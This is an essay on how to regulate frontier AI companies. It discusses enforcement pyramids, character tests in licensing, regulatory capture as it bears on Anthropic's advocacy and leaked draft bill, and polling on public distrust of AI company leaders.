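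Under this strategy, the regulator doesn't have to judge a company's character in advance. The same company could look unscrupulous one month and responsible the next, sometimes because a different manager was on duty. So the regulator starts by presuming good faith and responds to what the company does. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) describes a rival approach that sorts companies by type first and starts higher up the pyramid with those that are unlikely to respond to advice. This saves time if the sorting is accurate, but it might not be for frontier AI companies, because there are so few of them and their records are so mixed.

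Ayres and Braithwaite have a second pyramid, for whole industries, which starts with self-regulation. If that fails, next comes "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, the state approves them, and the state steps in if the company doesn't enforce them. California's SB 53 is close to this, except that a company doesn't need the state's approval for its safety plan. This could matter a good deal, because Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed one of a company's own danger thresholds but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it.

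### When one violation could be a catastrophe

Tit-for-tat is attractive for regulating nursing homes because a company that cheats every time fools the regulator only once before punishment begins. But if the first violation releases a model that nobody can control, punishment comes too late. Baldwin and Black argue more generally that a regulator controlling potentially catastrophic risks may not be able to climb the enforcement pyramid step by step, and may have to go straight to the higher levels.

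The strategy also depends on companies expecting to deal with the regulator again, which is part of why they cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion will fail with a determined profit-maximizer in a one-off encounter. A frontier company deals with its regulators constantly, but if it believed it was months from building a superintelligence, it might not expect those relationships to matter much afterwards. If so, its incentive to cheat would be strongest when cheating was most dangerous.

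A regulator also cannot retaliate against a violation it never discovers. Baldwin and Black's main example is sea fishing, where boats move around and inspectors see only a small fraction of landings. The quota system relies on fishermen to report their own catches, and Baldwin and Black describe extensive under-reporting. An AI company could probably hide a training run in its own data center more easily than a fisherman could hide a boat.

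Finally, the enforcement pyramid needs penalties that range from mild to severe. A regulator whose only serious power is to shut a company down will hardly ever use it, because the public won't accept such a drastic penalty for an ordinary offense. Small penalties also fail if the regulator can't escalate to larger ones. Ayres and Braithwaite criticize America's workplace safety agency for "flea-bite fines" that annoyed firms without frightening them. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of Anthropic's valuation. The EU has a much more complete range of powers.

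Regulators can still use persuasion. They could require tests, containment and incident reports from every company from the start, and use the pyramid for the smaller failures that tend to come before a disaster, such as a late report, a skipped test or a group of agents that nobody was monitoring. Being fooled once about a late report does little harm, and the company's response to the first warning helps the regulator judge how far to trust it with something larger.

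### Character tests in licensing

Some regulators judge character directly. The US Communications Act lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, ask about an applicant's "character" along with its finances and technical ability. For many years the commission had no written policy on what this meant and considered a wide range of factors, with inconsistent results. Judge Garland (2000) describes how it tried to fix this in *Contemporary Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*.

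In 1986 the commission narrowed the test to violations of its own rules and a few kinds of outside misconduct that bear on honesty or fair competition, such as fraud against another government agency. It would generally count outside misconduct only after a court or similar body had ruled on it. In 1990 it decided this was too narrow and that any felony conviction was relevant, though not automatically disqualifying. It also weighs how serious, recent and frequent the misconduct was, whether the owners or managers took part, and whether they have since reformed.

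The case before Garland concerned Michael Rice, the sole owner of three companies that ran five radio stations. A court had convicted him of sexually abusing children. His companies objected that the conviction had nothing to do with broadcasting. Garland replied that the FCC relies on its licensees' honesty because its system is "largely self-policing", so a person's willingness to break serious laws is relevant. The FCC also found that the companies had lied when they told it Rice no longer had any part in running the stations. Their lawyers conceded that the lie alone would justify taking the licenses away.

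The reason Garland gives applies almost word for word to AI companies, since they test their own models and report the results. The details of the character test are harder to apply, because a felony conviction is a clear fact, while few of the complaints about frontier companies have been through a court. An AI regulator that copied the 1986 policy would mostly consider whether a company had lied to the government, and would ignore whether its chief executive seemed power-hungry.

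The Atomic Energy Act similarly allows the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ask about an applicant's character. The issue came up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Before the undamaged reactor could restart, the commission had to consider whether its owner was fit to run it, because operators had cheated on their licensing exams and someone had falsified records of leaks at the damaged reactor. The commission allowed the restart in 1985, after the owner had reorganized the management.

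Financial regulators apply "fit and proper" tests to individuals. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority assesses a person's honesty, integrity, reputation, competence and financial soundness before approving them for a senior post at a bank. These tests may be the most useful model for AI, because the regulator can reject one executive without closing the company. An AI law could require similar approval for whoever signs a company's safety reports.

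Regulators seldom refuse anyone outright. Suhr, in *Broadcast License Revocation Fact Check*, cites Chad Raphael's study of complaints about distorted news between 1969 and 1999. Distortion contributed to three lost licenses and two short-term renewals, which work like probation. Those figures cover only one kind of misconduct. Regulators do still revoke licenses. Venta (2024), in *FCC Report 4/7*, describes a Pennsylvania station that lost its license after its owner pleaded guilty to a crime. But Radio & Television Business Report mentions critics who call revocation "a toothless bear".

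Refusal rates can be low even when a test works, because bankers who expect to fail tend to withdraw and firms avoid nominating them in the first place. But a low rate does suggest that regulators hesitate to use the test against anyone important. Rice owned five local radio stations, and it would be much harder to take a frontier model away from the hospitals, banks and software companies that depend on it, however badly its maker had lied.

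### A fine at ten day-care centers

A different worry is that writing rules for knaves, as Hume recommended, may make honest people behave worse. The standard evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, from January to June 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and when they were late, a teacher had to stay behind.

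For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Then six of the centers, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents more than ten minutes late. The other four served as a control group. After twelve weeks the six centers dropped the fine without explanation, and the counting went on for another four. These are the average numbers of late pickups per center each week:

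| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centers with the fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centers without it** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

So lateness roughly doubled when parents had to pay for it, and it stayed high when they no longer did.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two kinds of explanation and say their data can't show which is right. One is crowding out, where a penalty displaces a good motive. On this account, parents had felt they were imposing on a kind teacher, and the fine turned her extra time into something they could buy with a clear conscience. The other explanation involves no good motives. The contract had not specified what would happen to parents who were often late, so they would have been careful in case it was something serious, like losing their place. From the fine, they would have learned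 that the worst that could happen was a charge of 10 shekels, less than a babysitter earned in an hour.

The effect may also be fragile. In later online surveys about a similar situation, respondents said that a fine would make them less likely to be late. People may respond differently to a real fine than to an imagined one, but ten day-care centers are limited evidence for a general law about human nature. Gneezy and Rustichini also say that a large enough fine would work.

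It's doubtful how much of this applies to companies. A corporation has lawyers who can read the statute, so it is less likely than a parent to be guessing about the penalty, and its shareholders may regard a small fine as a business expense, whatever the staff feel. The second explanation therefore applies better to companies than the first. If a fine is capped at $1 million, a frontier company knows quite precisely what a violation costs. If its leaders had been holding back because they feared a vaguer and more severe reaction from the government, the law could make them less careful. The obvious remedy is a penalty that gets much more severe with repeat violations and goes beyond fines.

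Crowding out can still happen inside a company, because the people who do the safety work have their own motives. A researcher who used to look for unexpected dangers might start filling in government forms instead, and her managers might treat anything the law leaves out as optional. Ayres and Braithwaite expected something similar from heavy-handed enforcement, which they thought leads inspectors to concentrate on simple, visible violations and neglect the underlying problems.

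But rules can also strengthen the people with good motives. One nursing home administrator told Braithwaite's team that inspections kept the owner on his toes: "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." Mine safety directors would take an inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask him to insist that it be fixed. An AI company's safety team is in much the same position when it wants three more weeks of testing. Competition had weakened several companies' voluntary pledges before there was any serious penalty that could crowd out good motives, so good motives at these companies probably need support from rules more than protection from them.

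Ayres and Braithwaite answer Hume by arguing that institutions should protect the public against knaves while leaving room for virtue to grow. A regulator can do this by keeping the threat of sanctions in the background as long as a company behaves well, without weakening the rules themselves.

### Lighter rules for careful companies

Some people would go further and give careful companies easier rules. They argue that if the danger depends on who builds the most powerful AI first, a rule that slows the most careful company does harm, and the government should help that company stay ahead.

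Whether exempting the careful company works depends on how much faster and how much less careful it becomes. In the earlier example, the two companies have equal chances of winning, and the risk of disaster is 5 percent if the careful one wins and 12 percent if the careless one wins, now that a rule has cut the careless one's risk. The overall risk is 8.5 percent. If the exemption raises the careful company's chance of winning to 70 percent and it stays just as careful, the overall risk falls to 7.1 percent (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 12%). But if the lack of supervision lets its own risk rise to 7 percent, the overall risk returns to 8.5 percent.

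Exempting careful companies is also odd because a rule that applies to everyone already favors them. If the rule requires what a careful company already does, it adds little but paperwork for that company, while a careless rival has to slow down to adopt the same precautions. An exemption would save the careful company a lot of time only where the rule requires a precaution it wouldn't otherwise take, and in that respect it isn't the careful company the exemption was meant for.

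A more modest version is easier to defend. Companies with good records could get fewer routine inspections or faster answers from the regulator, while meeting the same safety standard as everyone else. Even so, Braithwaite (2002) argues in *Rewards and Regulation* that rewards work less well in regulation than in markets, because companies respond by gaming the system. A company that wanted the lighter treatment would have a reason to look careful, which is cheaper for a while than being careful. In his later summary, *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite prefers to let the industry's leaders set new standards and then pull the laggards up to them. This also rewards careful companies, which already meet the new standard, without exempting anyone.

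Someone other than the companies would also have to decide which of them are careful. Anthropic's August risk report concludes that the company's continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test, and Mowshowitz, who sees some merit in its reasons, replies, "They would think that." Officials have biases too. Mascini's *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) suggests that Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid appealed to regulators partly because it endorsed the professional independence they already wanted. A company also has more to gain by pleasing an official when a rule depends more on that official's opinion of it.

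Broadcasting shows the danger of letting a regulator judge a company's character. In 2026 the FCC ordered ABC, which Disney owns, to apply to renew its stations' licenses two to five years before they were due to expire. Disney and ABC sued, alleging "a retaliatory campaign" (CBS News, *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals*, 2026). Former FCC chairs said the commission was trying to censor the network (MediaPost, *FCC Review Of ABC Licenses Unconstitutional, Former Chairs Say*, 2026). The current chairman, Brendan Carr, says he has made no decision about the eight stations (Hearn, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*, 2026). Even if every station keeps its license, other broadcasters have seen what can happen to a network that annoys the government. An AI regulator with the power to certify good character could put the same pressure on a company that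 refused a military contract.

Published criteria would limit the damage, as the FCC's 1986 policy was meant to do. An AI law could consider only proven facts, such as a false report or a missed deadline. Those facts are a cruder guide to character than a well-informed person's judgment, but an official would find them much harder to distort.

Companies also change. If a government had given Anthropic lighter rules in 2023 for its pledge to pause unilaterally, those rules might well have outlasted the pledge. Any special treatment should therefore expire after about a year, and end immediately if the company changes hands or weakens a commitment that earned it. Withdrawing it might still be difficult, because if the policy had worked, the company would be further ahead of its rivals, with more customers depending on it and more money to spend on keeping its privileges.

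## Whether a company's motives discredit the rules it asks for

Frontier AI companies endorse some bills, oppose others and occasionally draft their own. They often justify the rules they want by warning that their own products could cause a catastrophe. Many people suspect that the warnings serve the companies' interests, and some conclude that legislators should ignore both the warnings and the proposed rules.

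### Three cynical readings

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes the main suspicions:

- Advertising: if AI is clever enough to kill everyone, it must be clever enough to run a customer's business.
- Distraction: newspaper space that goes to human extinction can't go to plagiarism or water use.
- Regulatory capture: if AI is dangerous, perhaps the government should trust only a few big, well-connected companies with it and ban everyone else.

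Many critics of the industry see talk of danger as advertising that makes the companies seem more valuable and powerful, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse him of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

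The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have argued since 2023 that talk of future superintelligence distracts from the people AI already harms. Heidy Khlaaf has made a similar complaint about Anthropic's safety policies. But concern about one kind of harm doesn't have to reduce concern about the other. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, Max Tegmark said the dispute was "starting to melt away", because people who feared losing control of AI had realized they needed allies among those warning of immediate harms. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* quotes him, and notes that President Biden's executive order of the same week covered both weapons and algorithmic discrimination.

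Yann LeCun accused rival companies of seeking regulatory capture in 2023. The most prominent accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI. In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published a talk describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature". Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups. In a statement responding to "inaccurate claims", Amodei said Anthropic shared the administration's goals and had not supported SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the largest developers, as 404 Media reports.

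The charge soon appeared in a leaked draft of an executive order, which blamed laws like SB 53 on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In the standard account of capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. Companies want the state to keep new competitors out, and Stigler pointed out that America's airline regulator had not let any new major carrier start since 1938. Companies often get the rules they want because the gains go to a few firms while the costs are spread thinly over many people. If a rule adds two dollars to every air fare, no passenger will travel to Washington to fight it, but the airlines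 that collect the money can afford lobbyists.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same laws because the legal shops had to close for a day. The Baptists were sincere, and their moral argument was no worse because bootleggers profited. But a politician could serve both groups while talking only about morality.

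The less public-spirited partner may also influence the details of a rule. In 1977 Congress in effect made new coal-fired power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Eastern mining companies, whose coal was high in sulfur, wanted the scrubbers because power companies would then have less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West. Letting power stations choose their own method could have removed much of the sulfur for less money.

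A rule that costs every company the same amount can also favor large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs each AI developer $20 million a year in testing, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20 percent for one with $100 million, which may have to close. If such closures free up $500 million in sales, and the large company picks up a tenth of them and keeps half of that as profit, it gains $25 million, more than the $20 million the rule costs it. It would then have a reason to support the rule even if the rule made nobody safer.

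This mechanism doesn't fit SB 53 very well, because the law puts its heaviest duties only on large developers. In its endorsement, Anthropic praised the bill for sparing startups "unnecessary regulatory burdens". Anthropic's closest rivals, OpenAI and Google, would hardly notice a $20 million cost. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way, but it was responding to an essay in which he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. His opposition to the ban doesn't determine which laws the states will pass or whom they will burden.

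Other kinds of rules could still favor some companies over others. For example, a law might require developers to be able to shut down any model they release. Anthropic could comply fairly easily because it runs its models on computers it controls, but a company that publishes its weights could not recall them. Some social media users have raised a similar worry about open-source competitors, and Sacks has said that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies more, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports. Whether this unequal burden is a reason to reject a shutdown rule depends on how dangerous models are once nobody can recall them, and Anthropic might be right about that danger and also gain from the rule.

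### What the early warnings prove

Alexander thinks all three cynical readings are clearly false, and gives three reasons.

He begins with experts who don't work for the companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. About 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, both began warning the public in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

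This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the worry to sell products. Hinton is a slightly awkward example of an independent expert, since he worked for Google, but leaving a lucrative job to criticize the industry is an unlikely way to promote it. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so anyone who discounts opinions for financial interest has to discount his as well. The survey doesn't prove that the danger is real, because researchers can be wrong about the future of their own field. Nor does it support any particular bill, since someone can put the risk of extinction at 10 percent without knowing who should pay an AI company's auditors.

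Alexander also argues that the leaders voiced these fears before they had companies to promote. In a debate in October 2013, when he had no job in technology, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he worried about an arms race and hoped to get AI organizations to cooperate. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in a blog post of February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched.

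Amodei could hardly have been promoting his company in 2013, eight years before he founded it. But someone can hold a sincere belief in 2013 and still draft self-serving rules in 2026. A founder who sincerely thinks his rivals are reckless has a public-spirited reason to want rules that hold them back, and he will also profit from them. His sincerity may even make him less suspicious of his own proposals.

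A company's warnings and its lobbying may also come from different people. Amodei hired Page Hedley in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley suggested that the company might build a coalition of labs to prevent a catastrophic race. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money. Amodei's fears were genuine, but they would have been a poor guide to what OpenAI asked for.

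Finally, Alexander says the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb", which is plausible. Most industries that want light regulation don't tell legislators that their product might kill people, and a company that has warned of a danger will struggle to convince a court that it couldn't have foreseen it. Anthropic's warnings also made the White House hostile to it. Still, people do sometimes try foolish schemes, and a company can profit from its warnings without any scheme. It might start out warning people sincerely, find that the warnings attract recruits and customers, and gradually give more prominence to the ones that attract the most, without anyone planning the change or even noticing it.

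### Who said it, and whether it is true

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Suppose a man who sells fire extinguishers tells a landlord that there isn't one on the third floor. He wants to make a sale, but his claim is still true if the floor has no extinguisher, and the landlord can go upstairs and look.

The salesman's motive does matter if he cites his firm's confidential records to claim that buildings like this one burn down twice as often as others. The landlord can't check the records, so he has to decide how far to rely on the salesman. If the salesman would make the claim whether or not it was true, he gives the landlord no information by making it. The landlord shouldn't conclude that the claim is false, though, because salesmen sometimes tell the truth.

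Companies' requests for regulation usually mix arguments with testimony. Amodei argues for outside evaluators on the grounds that companies have reasons to overlook problems in their own models, and anyone can assess that argument. A company's claim that a stricter testing schedule would be unworkable is mostly testimony, because outsiders don't know how long its tests take. To check the claim, a legislature can ask for the data or consult independent testers or a rival with the opposite interest. If nobody can check it, the company's motive is a good reason to give it less weight.

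Amodei warned in November 2026 that people shouldn't trust big tech to regulate itself, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Someone who thinks Amodei is a cynic can hardly reject that advice because it came from him.

The same standard applies to the companies' critics. 404 Media thought Sacks's charge would be more compelling from someone else, because he and Elon Musk had found a better way to influence AI policy to suit their own investments, by working for the president. That is a fair reason not to take Sacks's word for what Anthropic secretly wants, but it doesn't show that he was wrong.

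Knowing a company's motives also helps legislators decide which clauses of a bill to focus on, since they rarely have time to study them all. If they know that a company fears being shut down by officials, they can read the clauses on shutdowns with extra care.

### Cheap requests and expensive ones

A company's request for a rule can be evidence of good motives, but only if a self-serving company would have been less likely to make it.

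Suppose a legislator thinks a company is equally likely to be public-spirited or self-serving, and the company asks for a rule that would not hurt it. If 90 percent of both kinds of company would make that request, the legislator learns nothing about the company's motives, because the probability that it is public-spirited is still 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), or 50 percent. If the company instead asks for a rule that would hurt it, and 40 percent of public-spirited companies would do that but only 5 percent of self-serving ones, the probability rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or 89 percent.

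| What the company does | Public-spirited companies that would do it | Self-serving companies that would do it | Chance that it is public-spirited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asks for a costless rule** | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| **Asks for a costly rule** | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| **Doesn't ask for the costly rule** | 60% | 95% | 39% |

The last row shows that silence is weaker evidence than a costly request. Most public-spirited companies in this example don't ask for the costly rule either, perhaps because they think it is a bad one.

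A company can benefit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. A rule that costs Anthropic $1 billion and OpenAI $3 billion might suit Anthropic very well. The expected cost of asking for a rule also depends on how much the request raises the chance of getting it. If asking for a $1 billion burden makes it only 2 percentage points more likely, the expected cost is $20 million, which is a modest price for good publicity.

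By this standard, Anthropic's support for SB 53 reveals fairly little about its motives. Anthropic says the law formalized "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". The company did give up some freedom, since it can no longer drop those practices when competition gets harder, and it cites this as a reason for the law. But the sacrifice was limited, since the law didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause unilaterally.

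Anthropic's support for an AI safety bill in Massachusetts is somewhat better evidence. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions and proposed a requirement more like the one in Illinois. The objection suggests that the bill would burden a frontier company, though it might burden OpenAI more than Anthropic.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed the Advanced AI Framework, which could cost it much more. The framework would let the government block dangerous models and fine developers a share of their global revenue, with larger fines for repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York (Quartz, 2026). A self-serving company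 would have had good reason not to propose this if Congress had been about to adopt it, but Congress wasn't, so the proposal was less risky for Anthropic than it looked.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A few months later, on October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft could then be compared with what the company had said in public.

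*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the department, check the companies' models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

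The draft was weaker than the June framework in several ways:

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators** | A rating and assignment system stops companies from shopping for a lenient one | Evaluators certify themselves, and the company picks one |
| **Dangerous models** | The government can block or deter models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" | The department must show a court that the risk is foreseeable and imminent |
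| **State law** | Federal law overrides it narrowly, with doubts resolved in the states' favor | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and states can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan for evaluators in Anthropic's framework. On state law, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the same framework that obeying the federal rules shouldn't by itself protect a company from liability.

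Critics objected to specific clauses. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators who needed no license would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, was "viscerally angry" that the draft told courts to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but didn't tell them to weigh the harm of leaving it available. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it already was. Hashim, who reports these objections, adds that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules. But he considers the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research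 better than those in the FRONTIER Act, the main rival bill.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft a few days later. He said it translated some of the framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out things the company wanted, partly because its ideas on pacing were so new. He argued that the power to halt a model was substantial enough that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar shouldn't be so high that the power was never used. He said the damage thresholds came from California law. He conceded that the wording on preemption needed work, and promised to make clearer that states could regulate things like evaluators' standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defense at length and rejects most of it. He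 thinks the government has to be able to block a model that could do irreversible harm before arguing about it. He notes that the government already does this in practice, without proper procedures, as it did with Fable 5.

According to EconoTimes, Amodei went further on December 7, saying that he hadn't read the text himself, that his team had exceeded its task by producing what looked like a complete bill, and that the preemption language was too broad. He denied that Anthropic's position had changed. His explanation may be true, but it is convenient and outsiders can't check it. If true, it is also a little worrying, because a company whose chief executive doesn't read its proposed national safety law may be careless about other things.

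The leaked draft doesn't fit Sacks's theory well. He accused Anthropic of frightening people into passing burdensome rules that would hurt startups, but the draft looks much more like what Calvin and Hashim described when they complained that the rules would burden Anthropic too little. Both are accusations of capture in Stigler's sense, since an industry can gain from a strict law that keeps out competitors or from a weak law that displaces stronger ones.

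After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and the company was forced to withdraw its best models, it might have insisted on going through a court even if it cared only about the public. But fear of officials doesn't explain the clause letting evaluators certify themselves. An assignment system with proper standards would have protected Anthropic from a hostile official just as well, so the self-certification clause looks more like ordinary business interest or carelessness.

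Suppose that 20 percent of public-spirited companies would circulate a draft like this, and 50 percent of self-serving ones. A legislator who had generously treated the June framework as a costly request, and so put the chance that the company is public-spirited at 89 percent, should now lower that estimate to about 76 percent. These percentages are invented too, and someone who thinks public-spirited companies would almost never circulate such a draft should lower the estimate much further.

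Congress can decide what to do with the clauses without settling on a number. Requiring a court's approval limits officials' discretion, so it is defensible even if Anthropic proposed it to protect itself. A good bill could allow a short emergency block followed by a quick hearing, which would answer much of Mowshowitz's objection. Telling the court to weigh only one side's harms would be a mistake even if whoever proposed it had good motives.

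Amodei has promised to support mandatory testing and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement, and powers to block unsafe models, with federal law mainly as a minimum standard. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report, translates his statement, in which he says it will soon be clear that Anthropic supports what it said it would. The promise is easy to make while there is no bill to apply it to. Anthropic would give much better evidence of its motives if it lobbied for licensed evaluators it couldn't choose, in a bill that had a real chance of passing.

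## Public distrust of AI companies and support for regulation

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In September 2026, 45 percent of adults had no trust at all in those leaders, 29 percent had "not so much", 21 percent had some, and 3 percent had a lot, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same survey, 86 percent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it.

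The two figures don't show that people want rules because they distrust the companies, though that may be true. A large study in seven countries found almost no link between trust in technology companies and support for regulation.

### What the polls asked

*AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Other pollsters have also found distrust, but their questions measure slightly different things. The Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 59 percent of Americans lacked confidence in companies on AI, while 67 percent lacked confidence in government regulation of it. The public may therefore trust the government to regulate AI even less than it trusts the companies.

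Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but somewhat above the levels of 2023 and 2024. The question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, so it is a poor guide to what people think of OpenAI. *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that September in which nearly three in four Americans said technology companies weren't doing enough to prevent harm. This doesn't necessarily show distrust, since someone could think Dario Amodei is sincere and still think Anthropic does too little.

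Most respondents to the Quinnipiac survey probably didn't see slower development as a sacrifice, so the 86 percent may not reflect a willingness to give something up. For people who think AI is moving too fast, a delay is an extra benefit of a rule. In the same survey, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from the same week, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and only 8 percent said too slowly.

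A survey question would be a stronger test of support if it mentioned a drawback that respondents do mind, such as falling behind China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69 percent of respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China and 81 percent put safety before innovation, but Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how they would rank safety against competition with China. The 86 percent figure is therefore good evidence that people like the idea of independent standards, but much weaker evidence of how much they would give up to get them.

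### Companies with better reputations

The public doesn't view all AI companies equally badly. Anthropic ranked 15th in the 2026 Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations. Opinions also differ by party, including opinions of OpenAI. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) that big technology companies had looked left-leaning in his polls for a decade, but that AI companies other than Anthropic had shifted to the right.

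A company's reputation can be much better than its chief executive's. TechSpot describes a poll of young people in which 24 percent trusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei, about the same as the 26 percent who trusted Google's Sundar Pichai. Ratings of less familiar companies are also hard to interpret. Caltech researchers found that men were about 12 percentage points more likely than women to have heard of Anthropic, compared with 8.5 points for OpenAI. If a pollster lets only people who know a company rate it, the people rating Anthropic will be disproportionately male and will probably follow technology more closely than most.

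The party gap allows a rough test of whether distrust creates the demand for rules. If Republicans have warmed to most AI companies and Democrats haven't, Republicans should be less eager to restrain them. To some extent they are, since 54 percent of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too quickly, compared with 76 percent of Democrats. But similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. The test is rough because Republicans and Democrats differ in many other ways, including their views of a president who wants AI to develop quickly.

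### People who trust the leaders and want the standards

Some people trust the leaders of AI companies and still want independent standards. In Quinnipiac's polling, 24 percent of the public trust the leaders and 86 percent want standards. These add up to 110 percent, so at least 10 percent of the public, or about two in five of those who trust the leaders, must be in both groups.

This is a minimum, and the true overlap could be as high as the full 24 percent. The table shows how support for standards could divide between the two groups without changing any of Quinnipiac's totals. For simplicity, it assumes that the 2 percent who gave no answer about trust all want standards.

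| | Support among those who trust the leaders | Support among those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Strongest possible link between distrust and support** | 42% | 100% |
| **No link** | 86% | 86% |
| **Strongest possible link between trust and support** | 100% | 81% |

So the totals are compatible with distrustful people being much more likely than others to support standards, equally likely, or even slightly less likely. Allowing for a small sampling error, they do rule out the idea that only distrustful people want rules. People can trust a company and still want it regulated, just as many trust their own surgeon and still expect somebody to inspect the hospital. To find out which row is closest to the truth, a researcher has to look at how the same people answered both questions.

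### An experiment in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Dynata conducted it online in December 2025, and the results appeared in July 2026. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents' average agreement that "AI requires regulation" was 5.3, well above the midpoint of 4.

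Agreeing that AI needs regulation doesn't commit anybody to a particular kind, so the survey also included a conjoint experiment. In this method, researchers show people pairs of imaginary options whose features vary at random, then work out from their choices how much each feature matters. Here the options were proposals for regulating AI, with three features:

- the purpose was either to strengthen people's safety or to strengthen technological innovation;
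- the rules would come either from government authorities or from technology firms;
- they would apply either nationally or internationally.

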